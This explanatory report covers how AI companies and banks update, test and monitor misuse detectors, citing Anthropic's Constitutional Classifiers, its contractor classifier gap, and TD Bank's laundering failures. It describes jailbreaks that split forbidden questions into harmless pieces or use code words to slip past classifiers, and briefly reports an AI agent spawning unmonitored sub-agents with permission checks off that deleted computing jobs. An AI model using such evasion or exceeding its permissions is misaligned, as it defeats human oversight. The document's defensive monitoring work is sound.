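Sixty conversations from a few gangs are too few to train most classifiers, and they may share the same quirks. The team can ask a language model to write more, with different animals, languages, excuses and lengths. The team should also have it write equally varied harmless conversations, or the classifier may learn that any mention of a vet's bill is suspicious. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial conversations it generated from the constitution.

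Alfano and colleagues used far more data, with more than a million labelled passages in total. They had an AI agent attack their model in thousands of staged situations, and added conversations from real use and outside suppliers. Their detector was still improving when they reached that total. It also did worse on real conversations than on artificial ones at the same threshold, so testing only on generated examples may overstate how well a detector works.

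The team should therefore keep some of the 60 real conversations for testing. If it has generated 50 variants of one conversation, all 50 must go into the same set, whether training or test, or the test will be too easy. The test should also vary in difficulty. Anthropic's tests of whether Claude itself follows the Usage Policy include clear violations, ambiguous situations and long conversations, and the same mix would suit a detector.

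### A written policy or a trained category?

The quickest way to add the scam to the detector is to write a rule, such as an alert for any account that writes to more than five pet owners in a day and asks each of them for money. Scammers can get around this rule by opening more accounts. Even a simple rule may also fail for technical reasons. In *Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2*, Botelho (2026) had Claude write eight rules for detecting a piece of malware, then ran the malware in an isolated test system. Four rules did nothing, but Claude corrected them, and all eight worked on a later run.

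A trained classifier needs new examples for each new category. A policy-reading classifier is a language model that receives a written definition together with the conversation, so the company can add the lost-pet scam by editing a paragraph.

This flexibility is useful only if the model applies a new paragraph as well as it applies familiar ones. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues for using powerful general models because detecting misuse is an ability that should improve with general intelligence. Anthropic's results fit this. 凤凰网 reports a comparison of four model sizes in which self-assessment caught about 16% of violations with the smallest model and 96% with the largest, both at a 1% false-positive rate. When Anthropic removed all examples of hacking or financial fraud from the training data, Claude still caught 80% to over 90% of the fraud, barely less than before.

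That is encouraging for the lost-pet scam, which is a kind of fraud. It is weaker evidence about a harm that nobody has described, because Claude had learned about fraud and hacking from plenty of text before anyone trained it to assess conversations.

Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tested whether training on one monitoring task helps with another in smaller, openly available models. They trained a model to judge whether a conversation involved harmful hacking, then asked it whether an AI agent had done anything dangerous. The training gave it 75% of the improvement it would have got from training directly on the second task. Adding hacking examples also helped when they already had some examples of dangerous actions, even when the hacking examples outnumbered the others 14 to 1.

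But some of their models stopped following their instructions. One model trained to detect hacking also flagged chemical weapons and misinformation, although its prompt covered only hacking. When the researchers changed the question to "Is the user French?", it still answered yes for conversations about hacking. Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed both problems but slightly reduced accuracy on the original task.

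A company could check for this by temporarily rewriting its policy to permit lost-pet messages. A classifier that follows the policy should then stop flagging them. If it doesn't, future edits may not work either, including edits meant to protect an innocent group such as shelter workers.

A specialised detector can still be more accurate on the harm it was trained to detect. Alfano and colleagues compared Reflection AI's detector, a small probe attached to its main model, with Kimi K3, a general language model given their policy as a prompt. They set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a preliminary set. On the test set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The probe was trained on labels that came from a slower process, which applied the same policy but used many more steps than Kimi K3's single answer.

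The probe's advantage shrank on material unlike its training data. On isolated questions about computer security, it caught 78.7% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and wrongly flagged 2.9%. Extending the probe to another harm, such as biological weapons, would take new training data and a new policy. Alfano and colleagues hope to build probes that users can instruct in words.

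The two kinds of detector work well in succession. A policy-reading model can start detecting the lost-pet scam as soon as somebody writes the definition. Once people have checked its decisions, the company can use them to train a faster and cheaper classifier. If the scam disappears within a month, the company may never need to train one.

### Replaying past traffic

Before the new detector affects anyone, the team can run it on stored conversations. This may reveal that the scam began weeks earlier with a version about lost parrots, which would give the team more examples and more accounts to investigate. The test also shows how many alerts the detector would have raised each day.

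Anthropic ran a large replay after discovering that its biological-weapons filters had been off for some contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

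Because staff knew who had sent the messages, they didn't have to read most of the flagged transcripts, but they may have missed some misuse as a result. Anthropic admits that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its suppliers, for instance as a red-teamer. Such a person's transcripts could be among the 348 red-teaming transcripts that nobody read in this review.

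A replay also can't show how scammers will respond to the new detector, since they wrote the old conversations without it.

### Choosing a threshold

The detector gives each conversation a score from 0 to 1. The team tries three thresholds on its test examples and on the replay, and reviewers check a sample of the alerts:

| Threshold | Scam conversations caught | Alerts per day | Alerts that are really the scam |
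|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% | 4,000 | about 5% |
| 0.80 | 85% | 600 | about 28% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 150 | 80% |

If reviewers have time for 700 of these alerts a day, 0.80 is the best of the three thresholds. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 would catch about 20 more scam conversations a day but add 3,400 alerts, or 170 for each extra scam caught.

For a more dangerous harm, the same arithmetic can justify a lower threshold. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, so its classifiers are designed to block some harmless requests close to the forbidden ones.

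The team needs to set the threshold using traffic like its own, because a threshold that produces few false alerts for one group of users may produce more than reviewers can handle for another. At the setting meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, Reflection AI's probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary programming sessions in another dataset, but 5.7% of the harmless security questions.

### Running silently, releasing and rolling back

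The new version then runs alongside the old one on live traffic without blocking anything, which engineers call a shadow deployment. Anthropic tested its latest Constitutional Classifiers this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 to learn how many requests the classifiers would refuse.

For the lost-pet detector, reviewers learn the most from conversations on which the two versions disagree. Suppose they find that an animal charity's support chatbot sets off 90 false alerts a day. The team adds harmless examples from the charity and retrains the classifier. It then repeats the replay, because a change that stops the false alerts might also let through a scammer who imitates a charity.

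The team might first release the new version to 5% of accounts. It should assign versions by account rather than by conversation, or a scammer could resend a blocked message in new conversations until it reached the old version. Each alert should include the detector and policy versions that produced it, so that anyone handling an appeal can reconstruct the decision.

Before release, the team also decides what would make it go back to the old version, such as more than 1,200 alerts a day. A newspaper story about the scam might then lead thousands of worried pet owners to paste suspicious messages into the chatbot and ask whether they are genuine. If the new version wrongly flags them, alerts could jump to 5,000. The company can switch back within minutes if it has kept the old version running, but this doesn't lift the bans already made. Somebody has to review every account the faulty version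 affected, so the company needs a list of them.

Switching back also removes the protection against the scam. It may be better to roll back only partially, so that the new version stops blocking messages but still sends its highest-scoring cases to reviewers.

### Retiring old rules

Once the classifier has proved reliable, the company may no longer need the quick rule about writing to five pet owners. To find out, it can leave the rule running silently for a month and look for scams that only the rule catches. If there are none, the rule takes effort to keep and may add false alerts.

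A rule that has stopped raising alerts may still be useful. The scam may have ended, but scammers may also be staying just under the limit, or a software change may have broken the rule. Running the rule on old scam conversations would reveal whether it is broken. Those conversations should stay in the test set even after the rule is removed, so that testing reveals if a later update leaves the detector unable to catch the scam should it return.

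### How testing changed Anthropic's classifiers

More examples don't help much if a detector doesn't receive the information it needs, as Anthropic found with its Constitutional Classifiers. The original version, from 2025, used one classifier for users' messages and another for Claude's replies. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, according to Anthropic.

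*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could split a forbidden question into pieces hidden in harmless-looking text, and they could get Claude to answer in code words that a classifier reading only the reply could not interpret. Such attacks also made Claude less capable. Its score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find one that reduced Claude's capability less.

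They replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each reply together with the message before it. Testers found serious weaknesses about half as often, but the system cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front, which passed on only about 10% of traffic. They later replaced that small classifier with a linear probe, which costs almost nothing because it reuses calculations that Claude has already made. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines their scores:

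final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

The combination beats either detector alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the original | Real traffic refused | Testers' attempts | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and replies | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
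| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

An attack counts as a serious weakness here if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous test questions in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would.

The extra computation has fallen sharply by any measure, and Anthropic puts it at about 1% for the final system. How much refusals have fallen depends on the baseline. Anthropic's 87% drop is from the original study's rate of 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues measured only 0.073% for the older design, which makes the drop about 32%. The final design also refuses slightly more often than the two intermediate ones.

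The gain in security is probably real but hard to measure. If the final design were exactly as weak as the original, testers would still find no more than one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time, assuming each attempt had the same chance of success. The designs also protected different versions of Claude, and Anthropic changed the test questions and rewards along the way.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final design in more than 1,700 hours. Nobody in the reward programme had found one that got the previous design to answer all eight questions either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

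### How much testing can an urgent update skip?

At the threshold of 0.80, the lost-pet detector would flag about 170 scam conversations a day. The company would therefore let about 5,100 go ahead if it ran the detector silently for 30 days and took no other action.

A company can avoid most of the delay from testing by matching the amount of testing to the harm a mistake would do. It can start sending alerts to reviewers on the day someone writes the policy, because a false alert wastes only a few minutes. It could then instruct the chatbot to be wary of requests for vet fees, once a replay has shown that the instruction rarely affects honest users. Automatic blocks and bans should wait for the silent run. For a harm that could kill many people, a company might reasonably block first and accept weeks of unnecessary refusals while it tests.

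US bank supervisors addressed the same conflict in two documents, both of which they withdrew in 2026. Guidance from 2011 called for banks to validate new models and material changes to existing ones, ideally using people who had not built them. A bank could use a model with serious known faults only under tight restrictions, if at all. In a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering systems, the supervisors encouraged banks to update their models quickly as threats changed and stressed that the guidance was flexible enough to allow this. They did not exempt urgent changes from validation.

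The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced both documents on 17 April. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the older guidance. Another law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), describes the new version as a move towards flexible principles. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and OCC (2026) states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

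A bank can therefore change a scenario with less paperwork than before. The Bank Secrecy Act still requires it to run adequate controls, so a rushed update that left a gap could get it into legal trouble. The revised guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC calls "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that wanted to use a language model to apply a written policy to its customers' payments would have to work out for itself how much testing is enough.

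## What happens when nobody updates the monitor or checks what it covers?

A process for updating a detector is useful only if somebody carries it out, and only for activity that reaches the detector. TD Bank's US business went almost nine years without adding a monitoring scenario and left most of its customers' payments out of its monitoring. Anthropic had modern classifiers, but for eleven months it didn't run the ones for biological weapons on its contractors' conversations. TD Bank's managers knew about many of their gaps and left them open largely to save money, while Anthropic apparently didn't know about its gap. Fairly simple checks would have exposed the gaps at both companies.

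### TD Bank's old scenarios

TD Bank is the tenth-largest bank in the US, with more than 10 million customers there. In 2013 the OCC and FinCEN fined it $37.5 million for failing to report about $900 million in suspicious activity linked to a Florida lawyer's Ponzi scheme. The OCC also told the bank to set up a procedure for creating new scenarios when risks changed.

TD Bank admitted to the Department of Justice that its staff drafted such a procedure in 2017 but never finished it. From at least 2014 until late 2022, the bank added no scenarios, removed at least nine, and made no substantive changes to the settings of the others. In 2020 the bank's own auditors found that it still had no formal process for introducing scenarios, seven years after the OCC had raised the same problem. The bank hadn't fixed it a year later.

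The bank's existing scenarios were crude. It applied the same dollar thresholds to all business accounts, whether the customer was a Fortune 500 company or a self-employed plumber. No scenario checked for changes in a customer's usual behaviour, a standard sign of laundering.

The bank meant some of the removals to be temporary. Around 2011 it switched off several scenarios for detecting large cash transactions by businesses, planning to recalibrate them, but they stayed off until late 2022. In the meantime, the sham jewellery business described earlier put more than $122 million in cash into one account without setting off an automated alert. The bank's disabled scenario for such deposits would have raised about 161 alerts on that account and another 271 on business accounts controlled by Da Ying Sze, a launderer who moved about $474 million through the bank.

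The bank's monitoring of foreign payments was just as dated. Staff regularly updated a list of high-risk countries, but the scenarios effectively covered only a shorter list of "high high risk countries", which nobody updated after 2013. The Dominican Republic and Jamaica were still missing from the shorter list in December 2023, although employees had repeatedly found suspicious cash-machine activity involving countries like these. Executives also removed many countries from the scenarios, and they approved threshold changes only if these would not increase the number of false positives.

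Reviewing a sample of cases just under the alert threshold, known as below-threshold testing, could have revealed some of what the old settings missed. In February 2018, U.S. Bank settled a criminal case brought partly because it had stopped this testing. Afterward, a senior TD Bank compliance executive told an internal committee that TD Bank tested every scenario this way. But TD Bank had effectively stopped too. From 2018 through 2022, it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 US scenarios.

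### Payments that no scenario covered

Better thresholds would have helped only with the small part of the bank's business that its software screened. After about 2011, the bank did not monitor domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (the network that carries most US wages and bill payments), most cheques, or transfers between its own accounts. Between January 2018 and April 2024, these gaps left 92% of transactions (14.6 billion) and 74% of transaction value ($18.3 trillion) unmonitored.

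These figures imply that the average unmonitored transaction was about $1,250 and the average monitored one about $5,000. Concentrating on larger payments might be sensible for a bank that could not screen everything, but TD Bank did not systematically review that choice for more than a decade. It also left some very large payments unmonitored. The sham jewellery business moved about $120 million from its main account to its other TD Bank accounts, usually straight after depositing it. Because these transfers were internal, none of them raised an alert.

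The size of a gap in coverage is a poor measure of the harm that passed through it. Most of the $18.3 trillion that went unmonitored was probably innocent. FinCEN found that the bank had wilfully failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions, which is less than 0.01% of that total. The true amount may be higher, since FinCEN also required a review of old transactions, called a look-back, to find reports the bank should have filed.

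### Why Zelle payments almost never raised an alert

A product can also be on a bank's monitoring list and still get almost no useful monitoring. In April 2017 TD Bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money from one person's bank account to another's by phone. Employees had started to assess the laundering risk before the launch, but the bank screened no Zelle payments until March 2020.

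That August the bank added Zelle to two existing scenarios for wire transfers without adjusting their thresholds. The scenarios raised an alert when a personal customer had more than $10,000 in deposits or more than $9,000 in outgoing transfers within five days. But the limit on a customer's Zelle activity was $10,000 in any 30 days. The following invented examples, which assume that the customer made no wire transfers, show what this meant:

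| Zelle activity | Highest total in any five days | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends $10,000 in equal daily amounts over 30 days | $1,667 | No |
| Receives 20 payments of $150 in five days | $3,000 | No |
| Sends $8,000 in five days | $8,000 | No |
| Sends $9,500 in five days and at most $500 in the rest of the month | $9,500 | Yes |

Zelle payments alone could never trigger the deposit rule, because a customer would reach the monthly limit before passing the rule's threshold. The transfer rule could catch only someone who used more than 90% of the monthly limit in five days. Few launderers would do so, because suspicious Zelle activity usually consists of many small payments.

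A threshold of $2,500 would have caught the customer with 20 small payments. It would also have caught honest people paying their rent and a deposit on a new flat, so the bank would have had to test several thresholds and probably count the senders too. Several employees asked for a scenario designed for Zelle. Managers shelved the idea in late 2021, saying it was not "an exposed risk or regulatory need".

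A few months earlier, compliance executives had told the OCC that the bank was doing "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. This was literally true, but customers sent more than $75 billion through Zelle during the period prosecutors examined, and the bank monitored almost none of it. Some of the bank's corrupt employees received their bribes through Zelle.

### The "flat cost paradigm"

TD Bank expected every department to keep its budget the same from one year to the next, a policy it called the "flat cost paradigm". It spent less on US anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. In 2019 the chief anti-money-laundering officer referred in an email to the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the US budget stayed essentially flat.

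The Department of Justice links particular gaps to this policy. In 2015 the OCC told the bank to monitor high-risk customers more closely. Executives paused the work in 2016 for lack of resources, restarted it in early 2017 and paused it again, partly because of its cost. The bank told the OCC in three successive years that the new scenarios were in development, but it never introduced them. At a budget meeting in August 2019, executives postponed two other monitoring projects that they listed as opportunities to cut expenses, and they never completed either project.

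Old technology also made new scenarios difficult to build, which the chief anti-money-laundering officer gave as a reason for the lack of updates. This only partly excuses the bank, because it didn't create an effective manual substitute while it waited for better software.

Employees warned their managers repeatedly. They proposed monitoring clearing-house transfers after a risk assessment in 2012, and an executive refused. Another employee raised the gap in 2019 and 2020, also without success. In 2021 a technologist asked a colleague what criminals thought of the bank, and the colleague replied "Easy target", citing the old scenarios.

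Branch employees were just as blunt about Sze's cash. When one asked "How is that not money laundering", a back-office colleague answered "oh it 100% is". Some branches did report the activity, but the understaffed team that handled these referrals told them to stop sending new ones about certain repeat customers, including Sze's network. Several employees took this to mean that the bank had accepted the risk. Throughout 2020, the executive responsible for compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act also received regular reports that singled out accounts in the network. She later said she had not read them carefully because she assumed other executives were getting them too, but she was the only recipient.

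Sze had tried to launder money through many banks and chose TD Bank for most of it because its rules were the most permissive. Other launderers paid money into US accounts and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia. TD Bank managers acknowledged in 2019 that rival banks had tightened their rules and that this was pushing such customers towards TD Bank. Withdrawals in Colombia from its accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. An unchanged monitor can therefore miss more crime than before if competitors improve theirs and criminals switch.

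Even after TD Bank decided to drop a customer, it took nearly four months on average to close the account. Between 2018 and 2021, customers moved another $5.16 billion after the bank had decided to drop them.

### The penalties

Three laundering networks moved a total of about $671 million through TD Bank. The bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a criminal fine of about $1.43 billion and to forfeit about $452 million. FinCEN imposed a separate $1.3 billion penalty, its largest ever against a bank, and required an independent monitor for four years.

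The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) caps TD Bank's US assets at their level on 30 September 2024 until the bank has complied with the order. If the bank misses its deadline, the OCC can make it shrink by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% for each further year of delay. The board must also certify that the repairs have enough money and staff before the bank pays a dividend. This requirement directly counters the flat cost paradigm, because shareholders have to wait for their dividend if the bank underfunds or understaffs compliance.

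### Anthropic's missing classifiers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, revealed the gap at the company. The report is the second of Anthropic's regular assessments of how its models might contribute to a catastrophe. The gap concerns human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models and rate the replies to help train them.

In May 2025 Anthropic released its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the feedback platforms. About 50,000 people with access produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could ask the model whatever they liked, The Next Web reports. Outside suppliers had vetted them, but many had no screening that would have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for.

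Anthropic had a much stricter procedure for people it exempted on purpose. In May 2025 it said its staff manually vetted users who needed to be exempt from the classifiers, checking that their organisations were legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and had good information security. The contractors got a similar exemption without any of these checks, because their traffic carried a setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use.

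That setting also turned off logging. If it had only turned off blocking, the classifiers would still have logged what they would have blocked, and reviewers would probably have noticed a stream of flags from contractors. Instead, reviewers received nothing, and the only way to find misuse afterwards was to search the stored conversations.

Anthropic did this with the replay described earlier and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because someone would need help over several weeks to get much closer to a biological weapon and most of the conversations were short, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

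This is reassuring but not conclusive. The average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges over the period, so a person could have returned to the same subject many times in short conversations. If the review judged transcripts one at a time, it could have missed questions split into harmless-looking pieces. A single exchange could also be enough for some people, because an attacker might lack only one or a few pieces of knowledge, as thezvi (2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

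The classifier gap ended in April 2026. Anthropic also raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" because the earlier assessment had not considered the feedback platforms. It warned of an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" and said it was publishing the failure partly so that other developers would check for the same gap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which concerns other incidents, describes building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards. These controls address the same kind of mistake, but by employees instead of contractors.

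### How similar were the two failures?

TD Bank's conduct was much worse than Anthropic's. Regulators, auditors, consultants and its own employees had told it about the gaps, some of which lasted more than ten years, and it admitted to breaking the law wilfully. Anthropic's gap lasted eleven months, and there is no sign that anyone left it open to save money. Anthropic also disclosed the gap voluntarily, while much of what the public knows about TD Bank comes from a criminal case. Launderers moved hundreds of millions of dollars through TD Bank, whereas Anthropic's review found no clear misuse.

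However, the evidence about TD Bank is stronger than the evidence about Anthropic. Prosecutors investigated TD Bank and could have taken their case to trial, whereas Anthropic investigated itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can require an outside review of the company's risk reports but had not asked for one, according to The Next Web.

In both failures, somebody excluded some activity from monitoring for a limited purpose, such as recalibrating a scenario or letting staff work without interruptions, and nobody later checked whether the exclusion was still limited to that purpose. The excluded activity then produced no alerts, which managers reading a report could mistake for a sign that there was no crime.

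### Listing every channel

The OCC's order requires TD Bank to identify transactions outside its automated monitoring and to check that data from every product reaches the system. An AI company could similarly start by listing every way people can use its models, including public apps, business accounts, contractors' platforms, employees' tools and outside testers. It should build the list from the systems that run the models or bill for them, because the monitor's own records omit any use that never reached it.

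Part of an invented company's inventory might look like this:

| Route | Traffic that classifiers score | Exemption | Owner of exemption | Exemption ends | Latest test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat app | 100% | None | – | – | Blocked today |
| Approved vaccine laboratory | 100% | No blocking of virology questions | Head of biology safeguards | 31 March | Logged today |
| Contractors' platform | 0% | "Internal use" setting | Nobody | Never | Never sent |

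The company can then compare the number of exchanges its models handle with the number its classifiers score. Anthropic's 133 million exchanges come to roughly 400,000 a day, a difference that would have been easy to notice. Counting the flags on each route would also have worked. Anthropic's latest biological and chemical classifiers refuse about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which would have meant about 200 flags a day, so a count of zero day after day would have been a strong sign that something was wrong.

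The inventory should give the share of traffic covered, because a monitor with partial coverage may check almost none of it. Anthropic separately monitors the AI agents its own staff use, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic checks only 0.2% of some of this traffic. If 100 transcripts in that traffic contained something harmful, a random sample at that rate would have an 18% chance of including any of them.

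Incomplete lists also weaken look-backs. Anthropic overlooked a set of transcripts when it searched old tests for cases where its models had gained unintended internet access. It noticed the omission in August 2026, while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, far more than before, and found the same four incidents.

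No inventory will include a route the company doesn't know about. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to get an access key for models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they had access to one powerful model, Mythos Preview, without the biological classifiers. Comparing total use with expected use might reveal such a route, but a handful of people would barely change the total.

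### Exemptions that expire

Every exemption needs an owner, who has to explain why it exists, and a date on which normal monitoring resumes automatically. If TD Bank had required approval every 90 days to keep its cash scenarios switched off, somebody would have had to approve it more than 40 times. Busy managers might renew exemptions without much thought, but there would at least be a record of who approved each one. The owner should be one person with a deputy, because TD Bank's compliance executive ignored the reports on Sze's network, believing that others were reading them.

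Expiry dates would also catch old instructions that people have forgotten. In an incident described on ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on sensitive computers. Because of instructions left over from earlier work, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, all outside the company's monitoring. One of those agents deleted many computing jobs, apparently by mistake, and people found out from the damage.

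Automatic expiry of exemptions could interrupt legitimate work, such as a vaccine researcher's. Warning users two weeks ahead should prevent most interruptions, and it is usually safer to inconvenience a few approved users than to leave an exemption in place for years.

When a company exempts a user from blocking, it should also keep logging that user's conversations. Red-teamers need to see how a model answers dangerous questions, but that rarely requires turning logging off. If there is a good reason not to keep records, such as a customer's confidentiality agreement, the company should decide that separately from the blocking exemption and find another way to detect misuse.

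### Test cases and product launches

The most direct check is to send something the monitor should catch. An AI company could put a standard forbidden question through every route each day, using the same kind of account that real users have there, and confirm that the classifier blocks or records it. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, this test would have revealed the gap on the first day. The tests would take very little computing, though the company would have to mark them so reviewers didn't waste time on them.

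Planted test cases can also check parts of a system that users never see. thezvi quotes Anthropic admitting that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data were misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. Planting a few such transcripts would have shown that the filters were letting them through.

Test cases have to resemble real misuse. A simulated Zelle transfer of $12,000 would have set off TD Bank's alert and seemed to prove that the monitoring worked, though no customer could have sent that much. Twenty payments of $150 would have exposed the problem. A few obvious cases can prove that a route is connected to the monitor, but they can't show how much of the subtler misuse the monitor misses.

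A company should check what its monitor covers before each launch, and any gap it finds must be grounds for delaying the launch. TD Bank assessed Zelle early, but this did little good because the bank went ahead without monitoring it. The OCC now forbids the bank to add a product with a medium or high laundering risk until it has assessed the risk, put adequate controls in place and obtained the OCC's agreement. For an AI company, launches that need a check include a new model, a new ability such as operating a computer, and access for a new group of users. New safeguards should count too, since Anthropic's gap began when it introduced its biological classifiers without connecting them to every route.

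These checks would have been enough for a company in Anthropic's position, which presumably would have closed the gap once it knew. TD Bank's executives would have learned little from them that they hadn't already heard from their staff. A company that may be tempted to leave a known gap open needs a deadline with an automatic consequence, such as a ban on adding users to the unmonitored product until the company closes the gap.

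## How many alerts can human reviewers handle?

There is no fixed limit, because a reviewer can spend ten minutes on an alert or ten seconds. A company with too many alerts can hire more reviewers, raise fewer alerts or let its reviewers rush. For years, U.S. Bank limited its alerts to what about 30 investigators could handle, and it failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions. More staff would have helped the bank a great deal, but hiring can only do so much, because people in experiments miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time.

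Alert fatigue is a decline in how well people respond to alerts when they receive too many, most of them false. It can appear as a growing queue, less time spent on each case, or a habit of assuming that the next alert is false. Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue and allows more time for each case, but the habit can persist because the share of false alerts stays the same.

### Staffing the queue

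In the invented AI service with 10 million conversations a day, the classifier raises about 10,090 alerts daily, of which 90 are real. At 10 minutes each, a day's alerts take about 1,680 hours to review, which requires about 210 people working eight-hour shifts. Because the service runs every day of the year, the company has to employ about 350 reviewers if each works 220 days a year.

Suppose only 200 reviewers are at work each day. They can handle 9,600 alerts, so the queue grows by 490 a day. After a month, about 14,700 alerts are waiting, and a new one sits for a day and a half before anybody opens it. The reviewers could instead keep up by spending nine and a half minutes on each case, which would probably do little harm. If there were only 100 reviewers, they would have less than five minutes per case, but the queue could still be empty every evening, so a manager who tracks only the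 queue would not notice that cases were getting less time.

A second detector can reduce the work much further. Suppose it reads each alert more carefully, removes 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real cases:

| | Classifier alone | With a second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases among the alerts | 90 | 85 or 86 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| Total alerts | about 10,090 | about 586 |
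| Precision | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Review time per day | about 1,680 hours | about 98 hours |
| Reviewers needed each day | 210 | 13 |
| Overall recall | 90% | 85.5% |

The second detector misses four or five real cases a day. Catching them would take almost 200 more reviewers. A company might hire that many to catch biological weapons cases, but it probably wouldn't to catch spam.

This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every real case they read. Research on other kinds of searching suggests that they won't.

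### Why people miss rare cases

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* reports that participants missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that didn't into the normal work of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so that about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in one session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six spotted seven of the 15 cancers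 the group had missed in the clinic.

One setting was a hospital and the other a laboratory, so they differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. The study is the best available comparison for a misuse queue, which also contains about 1% real cases and relies on trained staff.

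Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people look for tools among pictures of toys, fruit and other objects. Participants who couldn't change an answer missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. Other participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed only 10% of the rare tools. People had often seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. They were answering in under three seconds on average, so this explanation fits a reviewer who rushes through alerts better than one who spends ten minutes on each. Even so, letting reviewers reopen the case they have just closed takes almost no effort.

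Boredom may matter more. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed 60 people who searched for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when Ts were rare. Professional reviewers may concentrate better than these online volunteers, who did a dull task for £12, but reviewing a queue in which 99 out of 100 alerts are false is also dull.

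Reviewers who do well overall may still often miss the rarest harms. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who sees fraud every day and a biological-weapons case once a year could be similarly prone to missing the biological-weapons case.

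None of these people were reading conversations, and a harmful purpose may be much easier to spot in a user's words than a tumour is on a mammogram, so the size of the effect could be quite different. Still, the effect gives filtering a second advantage. If reviewers missed 31% of the real cases in the full queue and 19% in the filtered one, as Fleck and Mitroff's participants did at rates of 2% and 10%, they would recognise 62 real cases in the full queue and 69 in the filtered one. The company would catch more harm with the second detector, even though that detector discards some real cases.

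### Doctors and security analysts

Hospital software warns doctors about risky prescriptions, and they dismiss most of the warnings. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. Many overrides are correct, so this figure alone doesn't prove that the doctors had stopped paying attention.

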